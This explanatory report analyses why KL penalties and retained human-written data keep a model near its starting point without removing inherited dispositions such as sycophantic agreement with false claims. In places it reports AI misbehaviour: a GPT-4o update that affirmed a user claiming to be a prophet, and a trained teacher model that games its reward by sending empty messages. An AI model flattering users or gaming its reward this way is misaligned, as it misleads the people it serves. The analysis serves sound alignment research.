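# Why anchoring cannot remove dispositions already in the starting model or in human-written data

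## What is anchoring, and what is it meant to prevent?

In language model training, anchoring means keeping a model close to a fixed reference while training changes it. The two main methods are to subtract a penalty from the model's score when its output departs from that of an earlier, frozen model, and to keep some human-written text in the training data of every round. Both are meant to prevent the model from producing repetitive or meaningless text, which can happen when it learns from its own output or from a score that only approximates what people want.

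Neither practice involves judging the fixed point itself. Suppose a user confidently states something false, and a model agrees in 5% of its replies. This is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, measured as the share of replies that show it. The model already had this disposition, though nobody put it there on purpose. The question is what happens to it when developers train the model further while anchoring it.

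### The stages of training

Developers build an assistant in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large and varied body of text, much of it written by people. The last, post-training, turns the result into a model that answers questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook revised in November 2026, describes three post-training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, it learns to produce answers that people rate highly. Developers often do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works the same way on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

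*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically on more specialised material (code, mathematics, text laid out as instructions) with some general pretraining data still mixed in. It uses less data than pretraining and more than post-training. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, and the field has no agreed definition of it.

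The starting model is the model that a given course of training begins from. For reinforcement learning, this is usually a model that has already been through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. It has therefore picked up the habits in its training text, which in the example include agreeing with 5% of confident falsehoods.

### The self-training loop

Much of post-training now uses text that a model wrote. In its simplest form the loop has four steps:

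1. The model generates many replies to a set of prompts.
2. A filter keeps some of them. The filter may be a program that checks answers, a group of human raters, or another model.
3. Developers train the model, or a fresh copy of an earlier one, on the replies that survived.
4. The newly trained model becomes the writer, and the process repeats.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, traces this recipe to a method called STaR. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on a problem, developers keep the attempts that reach the correct answer, and the model trains on those. In a later variant, the same model writes the replies and grades them. The survey concludes that in this whole family of methods, "the loop transmits bias as efficiently as capability".

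The filter can make a small bias grow. Suppose the raters are looking for helpful replies but find agreement pleasant, so an agreeing reply is 1.2 times as likely to survive as any other. This is selection pressure in favour of the disposition to agree. If each new model reproduces its training data exactly, the odds of agreement rise by a fifth every round. The share of agreeing replies goes from 5% to 5.9% after one round, which nobody would notice, but it reaches about 25% after ten rounds and about 67% after twenty. The change from the starting model's level is called drift.

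That arithmetic assumes perfect copying and raters whose taste never changes, but real loops are less regular. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave open models one of seven traits, among them sycophancy and a superstitious optimism about luck, and then trained each generation on text from the one before. When the new model imitated the old one's output, the trait mostly held steady or faded. Of 270 runs using free-form documents, only 12 showed growth of 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. Growth became reliable under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour one over the other. Each DPO cycle continued from the latest model and taught it to favour its predecessor's replies over those of the initial model. A disposition therefore grows when training keeps pushing it in one direction, while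 repetition alone does little. Raters can supply that push. Lambert describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o after which the model warmly affirmed a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet, and notes that preference data which overweights supportiveness can reinforce this kind of behaviour.

### The penalty for leaving a reference model

One form of anchoring changes the reward. Developers freeze a copy of a model, usually the starting model, as the reference model. For each reply the model in training writes, they compare the reply's probability under the two models. They lower the reward if the model in training makes the reply much more probable than the reference model does. Averaged over replies, the deduction is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when the two are identical. The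 deduction is called the KL penalty, and a larger weight on it, written β, keeps the model closer to the reference.

Anchoring predates modern assistants. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, borrowed it from earlier work on music and dialogue when they trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. They rewarded the model using a second model that predicted which text human raters would prefer. The predictor was reliable only on text similar to its training data, and a model trained to raise its scores could drift into text where those scores were meaningless. The anchoring penalty kept the model within the range where the predictor was valid. It also preserved some variety and kept the writing coherent and on topic, which the raters had not been asked to judge. When Ziegler and colleagues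 allowed more divergence, the reward went up and the text became less natural.

The penalty did not keep the model's habits fixed, though. Before reward training, the model opened its summary with the article's first three words for 1.3% of Reddit posts and 10.4% of news stories. After training on 60,000 human judgements, with the penalty applied throughout, the figures were 28.3% and 77.6%. One explanation that Ziegler and colleagues offered is that the original model sometimes copied, copied sentences were accurate, and raters penalised inaccuracy but not copying, so training reinforced a habit the model already had.

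Lambert reports that a KL penalty is still the most popular safeguard of its kind, and that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback use one as of 2026. There is less agreement about using it to train reasoning models, and *Scaling Up RL* (2025) notes that several groups have argued for dropping it.

### Retained human data

The other anchor acts on the training data and comes from work on a different failure. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) asked what would happen if most text on the internet came from models and later models were trained on it. They called the result model collapse. Over generations, models first lose the rare parts of the original data, then converge on a narrow range of output that bears little resemblance to that data.

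Chance alone can cause this, even without a filter. Suppose a round of training data contains 50 replies to confident falsehoods, from a model that agrees 5% of the time. There is a 7.7% chance that none of the 50 shows agreement, which leaves the next model no example to copy. In the simplest case that Shumailov and colleagues analysed, with perfect copying and only model-written data, the process always ends with a single output repeated forever, and each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. If the two outputs are "agrees" and "does not agree", the 5% disposition dies out in 95% of loops and takes over completely in the other 5%, though this may take a very long time. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that, in a similarly simple setting, the time until a word disappears grows roughly linearly with how often it occurred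 in the original corpus.

The remedy is to keep some of the original text. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on the previous model's version of a set of Wikipedia articles. With no original text retained, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts real text) worsened from 20 to 28. When they put a random 10% of the original data back into every round, the model degraded only slightly. Later work made this a general recommendation. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes each round's training set as a weighted mixture of human and model-written data. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves for simplified image-generating models that a large enough share of real data limits how far later generations can stray from the original. The fraction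 of each round's data that is retained human data is written α.

Anchoring is also used in reward training. Lambert recounts that OpenAI kept training InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, to predict pretraining text during reinforcement learning, because reward training had made it worse at standard language tasks.

Retained data protects rare features of human text, whether or not they are desirable. A rare word survives because the human text keeps supplying it. If 5% of the relevant human text shows people agreeing with falsehoods, that behavior survives for the same reason. Without the retained data, chance would usually have removed it.

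### Fixed and replaced references

A KL penalty needs a reference model. Some developers keep the same reference throughout training. Others periodically replace it with a recent copy of the model being trained, which makes it a much weaker anchor.

In the 5% example, if reward and penalty balance where the odds of agreement are 1.2 times those in the reference model, a fixed reference keeps the share at 5.9% however many rounds follow. If developers instead replace the reference after every round, the penalty limits only the change within each round, so the odds rise by a fifth each time and the share again reaches 25% after ten rounds.

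*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the general effect of resetting the anchor. In the idealised form of its method, ten rounds with a reset after each have the same effect as a single round with a penalty one tenth as strong. The paper counts this as an advantage, because a fixed penalty strong enough to keep training stable also prevents much improvement, while a weak one can let the model nearly lose its best answers partway through, after which learning stalls. *Scaling Up RL* resets the anchor because, as training went on, the penalty came to dominate and the model barely changed. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does so partly to let the model move meaningfully away from the initial one.

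*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes runs in which reward rises steadily while divergence from the reference model grows without limit and scores on held-out tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. If the reference is meant to preserve the original model's abilities, the collection recommends keeping it fixed and either raising β or stopping earlier, because refreshing the reference weakens the anchor.

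Roe and colleagues' DPO runs are consistent with this. In the runs where traits grew, each cycle used the previous cycle's checkpoint as its reference. When every cycle restarted from the initial model, traits grew in only one configuration, and that growth stopped after the second cycle. But restarting resets the model's weights as well as its reference, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the benefit came from the fixed reference.

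### The claim, in two readings

This report tests the claim that an anchor limits distance from a starting point but carries no information about whether that point is good. The KL penalty is computed from two sets of probabilities, and retained text enters training because people wrote it. Neither procedure distinguishes a bad trait, such as agreeing with falsehoods, from a useful one, such as knowing rare words. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) argues that almost everyone penalises distance from the initial fine-tuned model, and that the field has neglected to ask which model should be the reference. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) argues that a reference model that leans towards one of two answers biases the trained model's choice between them, and that replacing KL with another divergence does not remove the bias.

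An anchored model can still lose a disposition. In the running example, a model that stopped agreeing with falsehoods altogether, but otherwise kept its replies in the same proportions, would have a KL divergence from its reference of about 0.05 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) on those prompts. Ziegler and colleagues let their models move 6 nats in one task and 10 in another. A reward that marks down agreement strongly enough can therefore push it close to zero, even with an ordinary KL penalty. Retained human data limits the change more, but still allows a large reduction. If a tenth of the relevant data is human text with the 5% habit, and a filter removes every instance from the model-written remainder, the training set shows agreement in 0.5% of cases. That is a tenfold fall, but the rate can't go lower while the human text stays as it is.

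When an anchored model loses a disposition, something other than the anchor removed it, and the anchor may have made it harder to remove. For example, if the reference model agrees 5% of the time, the anchor penalizes the trained model for dropping to 1% but not for staying at 5%.

Anchoring can reduce a disposition if the fixed point is something other than the starting model and shows the disposition less often. Developers could penalise distance from another model that agrees with only 2% of falsehoods, or retain human text chosen to show the habit just as rarely. Either would lower the rate in a model that agrees with 5%. But someone would first have to identify the better fixed point by some means other than anchoring.

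## Why does a penalty for leaving the reference model preserve that model's dispositions?

A KL penalty applies to every departure from the reference model, so a departure is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than the penalty. If two kinds of reply earn the same reward, changing their proportions adds to the penalty without raising the reward, so the model does best by keeping the proportions it started with. A short derivation shows this and also how large a difference in reward it takes to shift a disposition.

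### The objective and its optimum

Let x be a prompt, y a reply and r(x,y) the reward for that reply. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives the reply, and π_ref(y|x) for the reference model's probability. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

`expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)`

where the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the replies that the model in training writes. Developers then average the whole quantity over a chosen collection of prompts, as *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) sets out.

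To find the best possible model, rewrite the reward r as β · log(exp(r/β)) and merge it with the logarithm in the penalty. The objective is then −β times the average of log[π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))]. The denominator assigns a positive number to each reply, but these numbers don't generally add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper set of probabilities:

`π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)`

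The objective equals β · log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes's rule. The reference model is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. Suppose β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reply is acceptable. If that probability is 10% for replies that agree with a falsehood and 100% for all others, a reference model that agrees 5% of the time leads to an optimum that agrees about 0.5% of the time. This is the probability, by Bayes's rule, that an acceptable reply agrees with the falsehood. On this reading, dispositions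 persist for the same reason that someone keeps a mistaken belief after seeing only evidence that has no bearing on it.

Korbak and colleagues also explain why developers can't drop the penalty. Without it, the optimal model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text (or on several, if they tie), even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They concede that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on choosing β and doesn't yet explain some regularities in how reward grows during training.

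### The odds of showing a disposition

To apply the formula to a disposition, sort the possible replies into those that show it and those that don't, and divide one total by the other. Z cancels. If all the replies within each group earn the same reward, what remains is

`new odds = old odds × exp(Δr/β)`

where Δr is the reward for showing the disposition minus the reward for not showing it. A model that agrees with 5% of confident falsehoods has odds of 1 to 19. The optimum then depends on β and Δr as follows.

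| β | Δr | Odds multiplied by | Share of replies that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.37 | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.007 | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | +0.1 | 2.7 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.82 | 4.1% |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 1.2 | 6.0% |

When Δr is zero, no value of β changes the share. Only a reward gap can reduce the habit, and β sets how much a given gap reduces it. A gap of −0.1 cuts the habit by more than half under the weaker penalty and by less than a fifth under the stronger one. The same arithmetic works against developers whose raters like agreement. With β at 0.1, a gap of just 0.018 in favour of agreeing replies multiplies their odds by 1.2, the factor in the earlier example of the self-training loop.

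The penalty does little to preserve a rare habit. Going from 5% agreement to none adds a divergence of 0.05 nats, which at β = 0.1 is a penalty of only 0.005 of reward. Going from 5% to 100% adds 3 nats, or 0.3 of reward. Pushing agreement down to one reply in a million would take a reward gap of about −1.1, only a little more than twice the gap that gets it to 0.04%. So if a rare disposition survives this kind of training, the likely reason is that its reward hardly differs from that of the alternatives, perhaps because nobody thought to look for it or the raters couldn't detect it.

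The odds formula needs a correction when rewards vary within a group. The exponential gives extra weight to the best replies, so a disposition can become more common even when replies that show it earn no more on average than replies that don't. Suppose the replies that don't agree with the user all earn the same reward, while half of the agreeing replies earn 0.1 more than that and half earn 0.1 less. At β = 0.1, the share of agreeing replies rises from 5% to 7.5%.

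### Replies that the reference model never gives

Under the formula, a reply with positive probability in the reference model keeps some probability as long as its reward is finite, because exp(r/β) is never zero. The total penalty for dropping a habit may be small, but the penalty per unit of further reduction rises without limit as the habit's probability approaches zero, so that probability is always above zero at the optimum.

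Developers cannot reduce a text's probability to exactly zero by adjusting a finite reward. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word. Its designers can set the probability of every text containing one to zero and leave the remaining texts in their original proportions, which is equivalent to an infinitely negative reward. This works for curse words because a program can recognise them, but it is harder for a program to recognise agreement with a falsehood.

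If the reference model gives a reply probability zero, so does the optimum, however high the reward. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, make this point about a training method whose target has the same form: it can only preserve or reweight kinds of output that the frozen reference already produces. This rules out dangerous replies only if the reference model gives them probability zero. Language models usually give every next word a nonzero probability, though the probability of a whole reply can be astronomically small, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 2.1 is enough to raise a one-in-a-billion reply to even odds.

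### Rewards that come from the model itself

So far the reward has been independent of the reference model. In some self-training loops it isn't, and then the penalty no longer keeps proportions where they were. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, work out the optimum when the reward for a reply is the logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives it. The optimum raises each reference probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to add up to one. If only two replies were possible and β were 1, a reply with a 5% share would fall to 0.3%, while one with a 60% share would rise to 69%. The penalty applies in full throughout. (A real disposition covers many differently worded replies, so these figures apply to it only loosely.)

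*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) reports a related effect when a model learns from a copy of itself that has been shown a correct answer. On a toy problem with 100 possible actions, two separate regions earned equal reward. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, kept both regions whenever β was above zero. Self-distillation collapsed onto whichever region the starting model slightly favoured, at every value of β. The model produced more correct answers from that region, so the copy was shown more of them and gave higher scores to answers that resembled them. Equal reward preserves the original proportions only if it stays equal in practice, and a model's scores for its own answers tend to favour the kind it already produces.

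### Replacing the reference after every round

As the earlier example showed, a rewarded change compounds when developers keep replacing the reference. If training reaches the optimum each time and the reward stays the same, the formula implies that each round multiplies the odds by exp(Δr/β), so n rounds multiply them by exp(nΔr/β). With β = 0.1 and Δr = −0.1, agreement falls from 5% to 1.9% after one round, 0.7% after two and 0.3% after three. With Δr = +0.1, it rises to 12.5%, 28% and 51%.

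With Δr = 0, the share is still 5% after any number of rounds. Replacing the reference lets the model move further from the original only in behaviours that the reward favours or disfavours, and all others keep their original proportions. If the reward changes between rounds, the reward gaps add up, so a round that favours agreement by 0.1 cancels one that disfavours it by 0.1. A developer who refreshes the reference to let the model improve therefore shouldn't expect this to remove habits that the reward neither favours nor disfavours.

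### How real training departs from the optimum

Nobody computes π* exactly for a language model, because that would require listing every possible reply. Algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) only approximate it through many limited updates, as *From Approximation to Emergence* explains.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that models usually stay close to their starting point even without an explicit KL penalty, because training begins there and rarely runs to convergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. So dropping the penalty, as some groups training reasoning models have done, doesn't remove a model's starting dispositions.

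Training can also favour outcomes that are already common on its way to the optimum. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse training as a series of small steps that increase expected reward. Each outcome receives a push equal to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If two outcomes earn the same above-average reward, the more common one gets the larger push.

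Suppose that 5% of replies agree with the falsehood, 75% politely disagree and 20% are garbled. Agreeing and disagreeing replies both earn a reward of 1, and garbled replies earn 0. By the time training has cut garbled replies to 2%, under their equation, agreement has fallen to about 1.9%. It would have risen to about 6% if agreement and disagreement had kept their original ratio. The effect helps here because agreement was rarer than disagreement at the start. If most replies had agreed to begin with, the same effect would have made agreement more dominant.

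Sinha and colleagues think that a KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it, and that developers have to tune it carefully. When they tested GRPO on a grid with four equally good outcomes and a bonus for variety, it concentrated on one outcome. In Nicolicioiu and colleagues' toy problem, even a small KL penalty kept both good regions. How far a real run departs from the formula therefore probably depends on the penalty's strength and on when training stops.

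The formula also treats every prompt and reply separately, while a language model uses one set of weights for all of them, so training that lowers the probability of one reply will change the probabilities of others. Korbak and colleagues point out that the exact optimum may not be among the distributions the network can represent. A reward that marks down agreement with medical falsehoods might also reduce agreement with historical ones, or it might make the model contradict users who are right, and the formula doesn't determine which.

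Developers also compute the penalty only on training prompts. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines it as a comparison of the two models in the situations that the trained model itself reaches. On all other prompts, the objective neither penalizes change nor rewards improvement. If a run consists entirely of mathematics problems, for example, the objective neither holds agreement with falsehoods at 5% nor lowers it. The habit may still change, depending on how updates to the shared weights affect behavior on other prompts. If developers then use the resulting model as the new reference, later penalties protect any side effects of the earlier round.

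Reward can also fail to remove a rare disposition, because it acts directly only on behaviour that appears in the sampled replies. If a model shows a behaviour once in 100,000 replies and developers sample 50,000, there is a 61% chance that the behaviour never appears. In that case, even a reward that strongly discourages the behaviour has no direct effect on it.

Finally, *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that developers commonly adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. If other parts of the reward move the model far from the reference model, they raise β, and a modest reward against agreement then changes the model less than it would have alone.

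### Quantilizers

A quantilizer is another way to combine a goal with a reference, and it gives an explicit limit on harm. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks randomly among the actions it kept, in proportion to their base probabilities.

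Quantilization is attractive because, as *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be when acting from the base distribution, which is ten times when q is 10% and a hundred times when q is 1%. This limit holds for any non-negative measure of harm, including one that nobody has written down.

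In the running example, a quantilizer that keeps the top 10% of replies might agree with falsehoods from 0% to 50% of the time, reaching 50% if every agreeing reply is in that top 10%. If the ranking is unrelated to agreement, the share stays at 5%, as it does under a KL penalty. A KL-penalised optimum also has a limit on how much more likely a reply can become, but it is much looser. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a reply can become up to 22,000 times as likely as in the reference model.

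Both limits are multiples of what the base model already does, so a tenfold increase in harm may be tolerable if the base is nearly harmless but not if it is already harmful. The multiples compound if each round's output becomes the next round's base. Keeping the top tenth three times in a row raises the limit from ten times the original base's level to a thousand times.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from the intended one. On all three, they outperformed agents that simply maximised the stated reward. A strict quantilizer, with q at 1%, clearly outperformed plain imitation of the human demonstrations in a task with a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and that much depends on how one specifies the base distribution.

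### When the reference only imitates someone trustworthy

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that choosing a reference model that behaves like a person we trust is a less reliable way to avoid the problem than it seems, because the model only predicts what that person would do.

They first observe that KL closeness doesn't carry over from one pair to another. Suppose a trusted person never agrees with falsehoods, and a model trained to imitate that person agrees with them 5% of the time. The divergence of the person from the imitator is only 0.05 nats, so the imitation is good by the usual training measure. If a tight KL penalty then keeps a second model identical to the imitator, the second model has zero divergence from the imitator. But its divergence from the trusted person is infinite, because it sometimes agrees with falsehoods and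 the person never does.

A careful imitator must assign a small but real probability to people doing something simple and out of character in a situation its data doesn't cover, and reward training can amplify that probability. In the paper's main theorem, Cohen and colleagues prove, for an idealised imitator, that a policy can wait for an unprecedented event and then switch to behaviour that gets near-maximal reward, with a limited total KL divergence from the imitator. The limit depends on how briefly the event and the reward can be described, not on how long the new behaviour continues. Collecting more human data helps, but extremely slowly.

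They looked for the same mechanism in a real model. The openly available model Mixtral served as both the reference and a simulated student, and the model in training played a teacher whose reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a total budget of 20 nats for each conversation, the trained teacher learned to send empty messages, which led the student to do the same. The teacher used much of the budget in the first few turns, because the reference model itself predicts more silence once a conversation has a pattern of it. With a 10-nat budget, this behavior appeared only partially. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the untrained teacher better than the 20-nat version in 89% of comparisons.

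Making a one-in-22,000 behaviour certain adds about ten nats of KL divergence. The paper suggests that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations have a teacher who keeps meeting remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If so, the trained model was further from the human data than its KL budget suggests. The paper advises developers to track the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per word, because a one-time switch adds little to the average in a long text.

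This evidence has clear limits. The silent teacher in the experiment teaches badly but isn't dangerous. The experiment doesn't test the paper's further assumption that near-maximal reward generally comes from simple behaviour, and the theorem concerns an ideal reasoner that nobody could build. Cohen and colleagues also don't conclude that KL is the wrong measure. They show that a limit on total variation distance, another way to compare probabilities, would be worse, because it allows only actions that maximise the flawed reward to become more likely, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted person.

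They propose a more cautious reference. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible model of the trusted person, rather than the average across all plausible models, and uses the remaining probability to ask a human for help. With high probability, a model that stays close to this reference stays at least as close to the person. No one yet knows how to compute the reference at a practical scale. The guarantee also covers only things the trusted person never does. If the people the reference imitates agree with 5% of confident falsehoods, a model can do the same and remain within the limit.

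## What does keeping human-written data in every round preserve?

Human-written data kept in every round sets a minimum level for each disposition it contains, regardless of the reward or filter. A large enough reward gap can overcome a KL penalty, but the retained data adds new examples of the old behaviour to each round's training set.

### The loop and its floor

Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request. Users pick one to enlarge, and a public dataset of the enlarged pictures can then be used to train other models. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) model this process as a general loop. In each round, the current model produces K candidates, and a person picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the candidate's reward. The next model trains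 on a mixture of the picked outputs and samples from a fixed reference distribution, which may be real data or the initial model's output. The ratio of picked outputs to reference samples is λ, so the retained share α is 1/(1+λ).

If each new model reproduces its training mixture exactly, the probability of an output x changes like this:

`p_next(x) = α · p_ref(x) + (1 − α) · p_now(x) · H(x)`

H(x) is the factor by which people's choices raise or lower the probability of x. It can't be negative, so neither can the second term, and therefore

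`p_next(x) ≥ α · p_ref(x)`

Summing the inequality over all outputs that show a disposition gives the same bound on the disposition's share. With 20% retained data (λ = 4), a disposition that appears in 5% of the reference data can't fall below 1%.

Near the floor, stronger selection barely lowers the habit. Suppose a filter halves the odds of agreement with falsehoods in each round's model-written data. Without human text, ten rounds would reduce a 5% habit to 0.005%. If retained human text makes up 20% of each round's data, the habit settles at 1.7%. Cutting the odds tenfold lowers that to 1.1%, and a perfect filter lowers it to 1%. By comparison, under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, a reward gap of −0.5 lowered the habit to 0.04%. To reach 0.04% with a perfect filter, developers would have to reduce the retained share to 0.8% or change the human text.

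Good behaviour has a floor too. If 95% of the human replies don't agree with the falsehood, at least 19% of the model's replies won't either, so agreement can't rise above 81%. Both floors depend on the human text bypassing the filter. If developers also filter the retained text and drop the passages that show agreement, the floor under agreement disappears.

### Where the loop settles

Ferbach and colleagues work out the long-run behaviour of the loop with and without selection. Without selection, H is 1, and each round moves the model part of the way towards the human data. If the starting model agrees with 20% of falsehoods, the rate in human text is 5%, and the retained share is 20%, then the gap shrinks by a fifth each round, and after ten rounds the model agrees with 6.6% of falsehoods. A model that started at 1% would rise towards 5% in the same way.

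Ferbach and colleagues prove a more general version for models that can't copy their data perfectly. A loop that starts close enough to the best available fit to the human data converges on that fit exponentially fast. An earlier proof covered only loops in which at most a third of the data was model-written, but this one allows any share, as long as the best available fit is close enough to the real data. Success here means reproducing the corpus, so retained human text can remove a disposition that the starting model has and the text lacks, which a KL penalty towards the starting model would not do. It can also teach the model a disposition found only in the text.

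With selection and no retained data, the loop converges to only the highest-reward outputs, in the same proportions to each other as in the starting distribution. In the earlier example where a fifth of replies were garbled, agreeing and disagreeing replies tied for the highest reward, so the loop would end with 6.25% agreement. When K is very large, t rounds of this selection have the same effect as one round of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of β = 1/t. Twenty rounds are equivalent to a β of 0.05, and the effective penalty keeps weakening as the loop runs.

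Exact ties are therefore very important. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that a loop without retained data is unstable, meaning a small change in reward can completely change its outcome. If selection multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.01 each round in such a loop, agreement eventually takes over. With 20% retained human text, the same preference raises agreement only from 5% to 5.2%.

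Ferbach and colleagues prove that when training combines selection with retained data, reward ends up higher than under the reference distribution, while the model stays within a limited KL divergence of it. The limit exists because picking one of K candidates can multiply an output's probability by at most K. If people choose between two candidates and 80% of the data is human text, no output ever becomes more than 1.33 times as likely as in the reference, and the divergence stays below 0.29 nats. But the theorem requires more than half the data to be human text when K is 2, and more than three quarters when K is 4, so it gives no limit for a 20% share. A weaker limit still holds at that share, because a fifth of the model's probability always follows the human text and at most 80% can go elsewhere.

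The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, ten rounds of selection alone produced a generator that made almost nothing but aeroplanes. The experiments then rewarded confidence in any class. This reward doesn't explicitly favour one class, but the class proportions still became steadily more unequal, apparently because the classifier's confidence is higher for some classes than others. When two thirds of each round's data was real, the proportions stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose before levelling off.

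Zhao and colleagues extend the theory to people who disagree with one another and are inconsistent in their own choices. If α is greater than (K−1)/K, they prove, the loop converges to a single limit that depends only on the reference distribution, α and the way people choose. The starting model makes no difference to it, so the loop eventually forgets the model's own dispositions. Whether a loop with finite K converges when α is lower is an open question. For the idealised case of unlimited candidates they derive the limit explicitly:

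`final share = reference share × α / (1 − (1 − α) · Q/c)`

Q is how strongly people favour an output, averaged across people with different preferences, and c is the average of Q over the model's final outputs. An output with Q equal to c keeps exactly the share it has in the human text. As Q approaches zero, the multiplier approaches α, the same floor as before. Disagreement among people therefore changes Q but not the floor.

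### When old data stays and new data piles up

So far the human share has been constant, but on the internet old text mostly stays while new text accumulates. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared accumulating data with replacing old data with new. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, then used each model to write another dataset of the same size for the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, error on held-out stories rose over the generations. Error stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to all the earlier ones.

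To test whether the larger training set explained this, they also tried equally large sets of purely model-written stories. Error still grew, though more slowly. Earlier work had shown that, for a simple linear model, error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if new data replaces old. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that, for the same model, error stays below a fixed limit if data accumulates, because the error added in round i shrinks like 1/i² and these terms have a finite sum. With growing sets of purely model-written data, the added error shrinks only like 1/i, so total error grows logarithmically.

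Accumulation protects a disposition less than keeping the original text at a constant share of the data does. If each round adds as much text as the original, the original is a fifth of the total after four rounds and a twentieth after nineteen. By then, the original text alone would keep a 5% habit from falling below only 0.25% of the data. With the filter that halves the odds of agreement in new data, the habit would make up about 1.2% of the accumulated data after twenty rounds and would still be declining. The decline is slow because every new model also learns from all the older, less filtered rounds.

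Gerstgrasser and colleagues measured prediction error and didn't test selection, so their results show that accumulation prevents collapse but not that it controls a bias. In their experiments with pictures of faces, the generator kept broad variation such as gender but stopped producing details like glasses, even with accumulation. Accumulation also worked when the stories they treated as real data came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as expected, since the method takes no account of where its original data came from.

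In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) study a loop that adds m human-written and k model-written examples in each round. They prove that if training shifts the rate of a disposition by at most δ from its rate in the training data, the model's rate never differs from the human rate by more than δ(m+k)/m, which is δ divided by the human share of new data. With a 20% human share and a δ of one percentage point, a disposition with a human rate of 5% could rise to at most 10%. The proof limits only the distance from the human rate, so it gives no protection against a bias that people already have.

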